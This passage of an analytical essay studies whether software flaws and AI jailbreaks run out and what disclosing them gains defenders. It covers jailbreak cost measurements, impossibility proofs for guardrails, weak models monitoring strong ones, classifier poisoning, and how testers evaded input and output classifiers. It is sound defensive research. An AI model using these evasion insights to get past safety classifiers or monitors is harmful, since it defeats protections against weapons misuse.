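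Neither study could detect an attacker who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both may understate rediscovery. In slides for a talk on the RAND study, Ablon wrote that comparing several private collections would be ideal, and that the results apply only to similar ones. The rediscovery rate makes a large difference in Rescorla's model. If attackers rediscovered 5.76% of flaws, quiet exploitation would have to do about 16 times as much harm as public exploitation for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 12.7%, it would have to do about seven times as much.

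### Frequent rediscovery in a very large pool

The duplicates also give a rough test of Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order. About 20% of the Chrome flaws that had a second report also had a third. If every flaw had the same chance of another report, and reports arrived independently, that share would have been about 6%. The share was around 30% in both Firefox and Android, where the same calculation gives 7% and 12%. Some flaws stayed open to new reports for longer, which may explain part of the excess. But Herr and colleagues also thought the rediscovered flaws might be easier to find, which fits Schneier's argument for disclosure.

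If some flaws are much easier to find than others, rediscovery can be common even when the supply is practically endless. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 9,980 obscure ones. In a year, an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each obscure one. The attacker can expect to find about 11 flaws that year, ten of them easy. Fixing all the easy flaws removes only 0.2% of the total but reduces the number the attacker can expect to find from about 11 a year to about one.

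Each attacker would find far fewer flaws after the fixes, but the total number of different flaws found would barely fall. If 1,000 people were searching with the same chances, together they would find about 970 different flaws in a year before the fixes and 950 after. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the fixes achieve. Frequent rediscovery is a reason to fix a flaw even when the supply of flaws is endless.

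### Bugs found with AI in 2026

AI models can now find bugs, and many people have access to the same models. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software security, that the projects he works on were getting a seemingly endless stream of reports from researchers using large language models (LLMs). He was inclined to assume that anyone else could easily find the same bugs, and to stop handling them under embargo. He also worried that companies train these models on users' prompts, which would make one user's discovery easier for others to find.

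Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed that maintainers should treat such bugs as already public, because a model that finds a bug for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for an attacker. Tarreau (2026) replied in the same thread that he was increasingly working this way. He merges the fix and issues a release, leaving unnecessary details out of the public change notes. He thinks the power of the researcher's model hardly matters, since a determined attacker can run a small one several times.

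Dahlman (2026) objected to treating all these bugs alike, since one might be found by running a small model on a home computer while another might cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought that dropping embargoes would slow fixes, because each urgent public report interrupts maintainers' other work. He was less worried about companies training on prompts, since the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. Cost is a sensible guide to how soon somebody else will find a bug, but maintainers often can't tell what a finder spent, and an attacker may get lucky with a cheaper search.

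Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, reported that several independent groups using LLMs had sent in the same issue while the first report was still under embargo. The vendor ROI AI doubted that this was common, because it had reported about a dozen bugs to one major project and nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so the lack of objections proved little. Lang's account is better evidence because his team handled the reports, but the remark that Bachmeyer quotes gives no numbers. We would need to know how many reports had no duplicate to compare it with the 2017 rates.

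ROI AI thought duplicate reports could help maintainers decide what to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, since a duplicate may mean that a bug is easy to find. In that case, though, he would drop the embargo, because working in secret can delay the patch. ROI AI wanted reports kept private so that maintainers could work at their own pace without helping attackers. Both wanted the bug fixed quickly. Frequent rediscovery makes it more important to report and fix a bug, even though it weakens the case for a long embargo.

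None of this shows that bugs are running out. Dahlman thinks there are almost uncountably many. He adds that LLMs have become much better at writing code that works, but that the security of that code hasn't improved as quickly, so LLMs may be adding new bugs as well as finding old ones.

AI could at least make depletion easier to measure. A developer could run the same model on the same code, with the same budget, before and after a round of fixes, and compare how many new bugs each run finds. The comparison would cover only bugs that the model can find, but it would control for search effort, which Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure.

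## Is the supply of jailbreaks endless? Proofs and measurements

The evidence on software comes mostly from counting flaws. With jailbreaks, some researchers have tried to prove that there will always be another, and others have measured how much work it takes to find one.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, claims that no set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. The journal IEEE Security and Privacy published the proof. In its announcement, NIST took the proof to mean that there will always be a prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules, and that "it's just a matter of finding it".

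Vassilev starts with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The developer's policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement about the unacceptable prompts that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives. This adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

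The argument has three steps.

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were only finitely many, one of them would be the longest. But anyone could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer prompt that is still unacceptable.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
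3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Then somebody could write a program that goes through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

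Vassilev's argument doesn't support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. That length has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful, which is all a guardrail has to decide.

A crude policy shows the gap. Suppose a developer bans every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so all three steps apply, and there are true statements about those prompts that no checker can verify. A one-line filter still blocks all of those prompts. The filter would be a bad safeguard because attackers can ask about bombs without using the word, not because of Gödel's theorem. The program in the third step also has to go through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so Vassilev already assumes that a program can recognise them.

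A second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit the length of a prompt, and it has the same gap.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a jailbreak, and that prompts that beat an old policy may fail against an updated one. He therefore suggests that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and add them to the rules. So even someone who believes jailbreaks can never run out sees a reason to report them. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is what matters for disclosure, and NIST's phrase "just a matter of finding it" doesn't address that.

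### Other impossibility results

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) had already argued in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they labelled a work in progress, that nobody can build a perfect jailbreak classifier. Their second claim was that a weaker model can't consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. This claim matters more in practice, because a developer may use a small, cheap model to monitor a large one, and an attacker may be able to communicate with the large model in ways the small one can't interpret.

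Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more careful treatment in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define an exact guard as one that inspects a model's answers, blocks every forbidden one and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether an answer is forbidden.

An algorithm can check whether an answer contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever do something harmful. Somebody could write a program that runs an unrelated calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a calculation will finish. If a policy bans all such harmful programs, any guard that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely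 many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, a developer can't have complete safety without losing some legitimate uses. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked harmless coding requests more often. The theorem doesn't show that jailbreaks must exist, because a model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, and the paper counts a guard that blocks everything as letting nothing forbidden through.

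An infinite number of mistakes can still be very rare in practice. Amer and colleagues show this with an artificial guard that uses a finite list of answers covering, say, 99.99% of everything the model will produce in ordinary use. The guard passes the permitted answers on the list and blocks everything else. It never lets a forbidden answer through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.01% of the time. Nobody could draw up such a list for a real model, but the example proves that no theorem of this kind can set a minimum error rate. If answers have a maximum length, as they do in practice, an exact guard also exists in principle, but it might be too slow to use. Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and others showing that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

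Attackers don't behave like ordinary users, though, so a guard with a low average error rate can still allow serious damage. Amer and colleagues suppose that a fraction α of uses come from attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden answer with probability σ, and that each such answer does at least λ of damage. The expected damage per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard makes mistakes with everyone else. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, 10% of those succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 per use. A fix that halves σ halves the expected damage, even if infinitely many jailbreaks remain. Finding σ for a given model requires testing.

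One of these results does bear directly on how developers fix jailbreaks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which is about programs that AI agents run, includes a short proof that no finite blacklist can cover an infinite set of dangerous programs. The same limit applies to blocking prompts one at a time, but not to a classifier that recognises a whole family of techniques.

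Amer and colleagues recommend that safety requirements specify a tolerable error rate against a stated kind of attacker, since nobody can promise perfection. This requires measuring how hard it is for such an attacker to succeed.

### The price of a jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what it costs to find a reliable jailbreak for four leading models. The project belongs to FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs. The team gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few developed in-house. Most jailbreaks combine several techniques, and these 67 can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 of those combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

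They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests, reviewed by outside experts, that would be dangerous to answer no matter who asked. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all 360 requests. When each request was sent ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

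Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, or 54 of 72. Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many tests, so they screened the combinations first. A combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before they tested it on all 72.

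| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

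The tester's experience made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

The $58 and $278 are averages, the amount spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were very similar, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one, correcting for overlap. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

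FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5 by presenting $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every area. The team counted any attack that was universal in at least one area, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, and nobody has found a jailbreak at that price. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average, and the limit is based on the cost of those attempts. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher limit. The figure also applies only to someone searching this way with FAR.AI's tools. A skilled person with a new idea might spend much less.

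Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's output, which they consider powerful but often more complex and expensive. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported. I trust the ranking of the models more than the prices.

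 The ranking stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, while the dollar figures moved a good deal.

The 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 all come from the same 67 techniques, so they aren't 385 separate weaknesses. The tester kept returning to a small set of techniques that tends to work. A fix that covered those few might remove most of the 385, though the team didn't test any fixes. The launch post claims that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are similarly optimistic, but Gleave runs FAR.AI, so their view isn't independent support.

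The team expected developers to have blocked widely shared jailbreak prompts, so it rarely used published ones word for word. Instead, it wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. If the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did block the exact wording of public jailbreaks, the results for those models show that this helped little.

Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. In four of the five areas, the expert combinations included about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for the older Grok 4.3, or more. The exception was biology, with ten for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

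### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how long its experts take to do it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both were tested for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

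But the expert spent the ten minutes finding and applying someone else's publicly known jailbreak, and the seven hours developing a new one. So the comparison doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder. It does suggest that the public jailbreaks had stopped working on the later system, since otherwise the expert would presumably have used one. That is a kind of depletion, and it matters most for attackers who can only copy existing jailbreaks.

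Two systems are also a small sample, and AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different developers. AISI found much less progress outside biology, and some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models weren't noticeably more robust, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

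AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, while FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible because AISI's experts can invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI recombined a fixed set of techniques. Seven hours of an expert's time, the figure for an older system, would cost $700 at $100 an hour, far below FAR.AI's $14,000 limit. This isn't an estimate for either newer model, but it shows why the price of random search shouldn't be taken as the price for a skilled attacker.

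The price of the cheapest adequate model may matter more to a serious attacker than the price of the best-defended one. If Grok 4.5 gives equally useful help, somebody who can't get past Fable 5 can switch to it. FAR.AI didn't assess the accuracy of the answers, so its results don't show how much an attacker loses by switching. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still allow time for other defences before cheaper models catch up.

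### Why the cost has risen

The number of jailbreaks is unlimited for practical purposes. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone give over 100 million combinations. It would be more useful to know how many families of techniques there are, but nobody does.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find for at least some models. Ten minutes with a public jailbreak was once enough to get past the biological safeguards of a leading system, while a later system took an expert most of a working day. Other models still take very little effort to jailbreak. Since both kinds of model are on sale at the same time, jailbreaks don't have to be easy to find.

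It is much harder to say how much of the increase came from fixing reported jailbreaks. AISI credits new safety training, extra monitoring systems, and greater effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies describes finding attacks, reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helping to fix them. Those companies also make the two models that resisted FAR.AI's tests. But both companies had also spent more than a year building layered defences, so their models might have done just as well without the reports.

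FAR.AI's data contain some evidence that the general defences account for much of the models' resistance to jailbreaks. The team recorded how often each company's system rejected a harmful request before the model generated any answer. Google's system rejected at least 97% of the biology requests at this stage, but no more than about 3% in any other area. xAI's rejected over 80% in biology and under 40% everywhere else. Biology was also the only area where random search found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. A filter that covers the whole subject seems a more likely explanation than a series of fixes for individual jailbreaks. Such a filter can't be the only effective defence, since OpenAI's system rejected few chemical or explosives requests at this stage and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every attack.

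Even so, developers may have trained those filters on reported jailbreaks, or started building them because of the reports. A before-and-after test like the one suggested for software bugs could isolate the effect of disclosure, provided the developer fixed only what outsiders had reported. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted results before publishing, so repeating its tests could show whether they had blocked these combinations. But the companies could pass by training against the same 67 techniques, so a fair test would also need techniques they hadn't seen.

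## What defenders gain from a reported jailbreak: the experiments

A few researchers have tested safeguards before and after a fix, though mostly with attacks they chose themselves. These tests help show whether the fix stops only the reported prompt or the whole family of related attacks, which largely determines how much defenders gain from a report.

### Turning one report into a classifier

A classifier trained on a single prompt might learn an incidental feature of it, such as its length or opening words, and miss the strategy that makes it work. So the developer first gives the reported jailbreak to a language model and asks it to apply the same strategy to many other harmful requests. The developer mixes these variants with harmless prompts and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. A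 lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

The developer then needs to test the classifier on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data, preferably ones that differ from the reported one in more than wording. It also has to count how many ordinary requests the classifier blocks, because a classifier that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### The Rapid Response experiment

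Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this procedure in *Rapid Response* (2024). They used six known jailbreaking strategies and three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones. They guarded each model with Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, which checked requests before the model answered. For each strategy, the team prepared one set of attacks to supply the "reported" examples, a second to test the same form of the strategy, and a third to test an altered form that the defender hadn't seen. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set.

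In the main test, the defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts to write variants of each, and the team compared five ways of using the results. Retraining the guard worked best, cutting the average success rate more than 240-fold on the known forms and more than 15-fold on the altered forms. Text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same variants also cut success more than 15-fold on the known forms but did considerably worse on the altered ones, so how broad a fix a report leads to depends on what the developer does with it.

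The variants accounted for much of the benefit. When the team trained the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks in the two test sets succeeded. With the full number of variants, that fell to about 1.3%. The variants helped even though the language model often failed to reproduce the strategy or the harmful request faithfully. More real examples generally helped too, but one per strategy was enough for a large reduction. This fits Rescorla's remark about the 513th buffer overflow.

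To keep the fix from blocking more of everything, Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the retrained guard refused as many training prompts as before. They then tested it on WildChat, a public collection of requests people had sent to ChatGPT, and describe the increase in refusals as minimal. They suspect that retraining helped partly by teaching the guard what WildChat requests look like. The collection's compilers had also filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contains few legitimate requests from chemists or security testers that resemble harmful ones. A fix is most likely to block requests like these, as happened with Fable 5.

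The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who disagree with Google about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. But the altered attacks still belonged to the same six strategies. An attacker who kept using those strategies would need roughly 15 times as many attempts as before. Peng and colleagues didn't test a seventh strategy, and an attacker who knew one might need no more attempts than before.

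They also assumed that the developer could spot a jailbroken answer after sending it. In practice, the developer may miss it, and they recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties as ways to learn of new jailbreaks sooner. A report adds little if the developer's monitoring would have caught the same technique the same day. It helps much more when a single answer could do serious harm, because monitoring can only find a jailbreak after somebody has used it. The developer still has to act on the report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act on a finding.

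### Later work on updating safeguards

Later studies also found that classifiers do poorly on techniques they haven't seen. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but did much worse after the researchers rewrote them using three techniques absent from its training. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports similar drops in two other tests of existing guards, from 82% to 57% and from 77% to 39%. Its own retrained guard caught 94% of attacks from ten jailbreaking methods. These results confirm that updates are necessary, but they don't show that updated guards keep working once attackers respond.

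Retraining the model itself may work less well than retraining a classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, mention preliminary experiments in which they trained a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded against it. The training didn't reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code, which is partly why they turned to separate classifiers.

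*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial version of the procedure at the security company Sangfor. Sangfor's staff collect new techniques from clients, their own testing, research papers and security forums, and assemble at least 30 examples of each technique before generating more. Peng and colleagues' main test used only one example, but 30 is still a manageable number. Sangfor's use of public sources complicates the case for secrecy, because companies like it can't use a jailbreak report to protect their clients if the finder tells only one AI developer and never publishes.

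Updating from examples also creates a weakness. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how attackers could corrupt the retrained classifier by getting manipulated examples into its training data. Developers therefore have to check reports before training on them.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to block jailbreaks before anyone reported them. They wrote rules, which they call a constitution, listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote examples of each kind, and the team translated, reworded and disguised them, partly with known jailbreaking techniques. They then trained one classifier on the results to check requests and another to check answers as the protected model produced them.

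For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and they estimate that 183 took an active part. The testers knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and cautiously describe it as more than 3,000 hours.

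None of the 113 reports obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One appeared to, but the team traced the result to a bug in the surrounding software that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. The bug was routine to fix, but the team would have missed it if they had tested only the classifier.

But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues built a lighter version targeting chemical weapons content. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a fixed set of attacks held out of training, the model blocked over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them.

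Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports a public demonstration that February, again with questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. The safeguards held for five days, and then four people got all eight answers. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline-universal one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

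The two tests took roughly similar effort, but only the second produced a universal jailbreak. The results can't show how much of the difference came from using a system that refused fewer requests. The demonstration also set fewer questions, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by trying to follow the instructions.

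Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demonstration measured how long a safeguard lasted without updates. The company says that in normal use it could monitor accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers once somebody got past them. Doing this on the sixth day might have stopped the later winners, or might only have made them look for another jailbreak.

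In May, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system it hadn't yet released. It later moved the bounty to Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public forums, so the person reporting a jailbreak didn't have to be the one who found it.

### What testing changed in the next version

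*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of Anthropic's old design turned up two broad classes of attack. Both worked because one classifier read the request and another read the answer, so neither could evaluate the two together. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. This is better than blocking each prompt because it removes a weakness that many prompts could exploit.

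Outsiders probably helped to find that blind spot, since some of the most successful strategies in the public demonstration also disguised answers from the output classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues credit additional testing in general, and it isn't clear how much outside reports contributed.

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the old pair, so the team added a classifier that needed less. It screened every conversation and passed only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model already produces while answering. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

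Testers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
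|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is about a quarter of the old design's, but that estimate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The old rate would have produced between three and four. If nothing had improved and every query had the same independent chance of finding one, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together give stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. But the versions protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments between some rounds. The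 team argues that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

Universal jailbreaks also seem to have become harder to find. The four against the old design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own accounts, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. Bounty testers found none against the final, two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on this version, less than half the time participants spent on the public demonstration, so their failure to find one is encouraging but hardly conclusive.

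Wrongly refused requests fell by about a third, from 0.073% of real traffic with the version of the old design in the new comparison to 0.05% with the final version. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase measured for the 2025 system. The final version refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones but took far less compute to run. All the versions were far below the prototype's 44%.

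Fixing simple jailbreaks may also leave attackers with clumsier ones that give less reliable help, because a model performs worse when requests and answers are disguised. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests, however, that attackers might find new methods that reduce accuracy less.

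### Why fixed tests flatter a fix

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many defences that had passed tests on fixed attacks, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

A test on a fixed list of attacks measures their average success rate, but an attacker can choose the best one. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ten kinds of jailbreak, each of which works half the time. A fix that completely blocks nine kinds cuts the average success rate from 50% to 5%. An attacker who switches to the tenth still succeeds half the time, and is delayed only by having to find out which kind still works.

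People who spend weeks attacking one classifier find prompts that exploit its particular mistakes, and those prompts may fail against a different classifier that is no stronger overall. When Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks from their first bounty against improved classifiers, fewer succeeded. They cautioned that the result might not be representative, because the testers had never targeted the improved classifiers.

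The work of Sharma and colleagues shows how misleading a fixed test can be. In their automated test of the lighter system, no single technique for transforming prompts got answers to all ten questions, and they took this as a sign that the classifiers protected against universal jailbreaks. But participants in the public demonstration, which apparently used a similar system, found a universal jailbreak in a week. They could combine techniques, see what failed and try again.

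Models may even become more cautious when they recognize a known attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across the models tested. But Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the same benchmark's plain requests. Perhaps they had learned to treat familiar jailbreak wording as a warning sign. If so, their results are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar wording. The average increase was also much smaller than the 19.8 percentage points in an earlier release, but the paper warns against reading this as better safety, since the models, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed.

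A fixed test is a reasonable measure of how well a model resists people who copy a published prompt and give up when it fails, but its percentage doesn't apply to people who will keep trying. The test is also easy to repeat after every update, and can show when a developer has accidentally undone an earlier fix.

Adaptive tests, by contrast, can underestimate how long a skilled attacker would need to break a live service's safeguards. Anthropic told its first testers how the safeguards were built and let them make repeated attempts that might have got an ordinary account banned.

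### Outside reports compared with in-house work

No experiment has yet measured whether a stream of outside reports makes the next jailbreak harder to find than the same amount of in-house work would. Peng and colleagues simulated reports with attacks they generated themselves. Anthropic changed its rules, training data and classifier design while also taking in findings from its own staff, paid testers and outside organisations, so its results can't show which of these mattered most.

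Outside testing appears cheap when only prize money is counted. The first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and the demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Few companies could hire experts at those rates. However, these figures exclude the cost of running the programmes and checking reports, and many of the hours produced nothing useful. Participants also had no guarantee of being paid, and most won nothing.

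Outsiders may bring ideas that a company's own team wouldn't think of, especially if that team has worked on the same classifiers for a long time. The company's researchers can see the training data and the scores, and can run automated attacks continuously. In-house work can also draw on outsiders' ideas. Sharma and colleagues generated some of their training attacks by giving a language model descriptions of jailbreaks that other people had published.

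To separate the two, a developer could take three copies of the same safeguard, leave the first unchanged, improve the second using only outside reports, and improve the third using only its own research, with the same budget for the second and third. All three would have to refuse the same share of harmless requests, because otherwise a copy could resist more jailbreaks just by blocking more requests. New testers who didn't know which copy was which would then try to find a universal jailbreak for each. The developer could let them keep adapting after their first attempts failed, and compare the time and money they needed.

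Even this would measure only one round, and the advantage could change as outsiders ran out of easy finds or the in-house team ran out of new ideas. Repeating it with later models would be expensive. A developer could start more modestly by recording which reports led to which changes to its classifiers and how much longer testers took to break the next version.

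## What attackers do with published techniques

Attackers don't take part in controlled tests of safeguards, so researchers can learn how they use published techniques only by observing them. Most of these observations come from ordinary software, where researchers have recorded attacks on the same flaws before and after disclosure.

### Before and after disclosure

Rescorla expected the few attackers who exploit a flaw in secret to do less damage than the many who exploit it once it is public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) made what they believed was the first attempt to measure the secret attacks. They worked at Symantec, whose security software recorded the programs downloaded on 11 million computers. When Symantec identified a malicious file that exploited a known flaw, Bilge and Dumitras searched the older records for the file's first download. If that was before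 the flaw's disclosure, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, found 18 software flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody had previously reported such early attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attackers used 15 of the flaws against 102 computers or fewer each, and the other three against about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million.

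After disclosure, attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This fits Rescorla's expectation, but the figures from before disclosure count downloads of malicious files, while the later ones count detections by antivirus software that could by then recognize the attacks. This change in measurement could explain a twofold rise, but probably not a 100,000-fold one.

The number of attacks also doesn't reliably indicate how much damage they do. A quiet attacker who picks a few valuable targets may do more harm than a worm that infects thousands of home computers. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at industrial control systems, used one of the 18 flaws. The method also missed 24 secretly exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about, partly because it couldn't detect attacks through websites and rarely detected narrowly targeted ones.

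Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so silence wouldn't have kept the flaws from them. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws attackers took up only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days of it. Attackers can be faster when somebody also publishes working code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes decoy computers that recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet product within six days of the code's release.

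### The honeypot study

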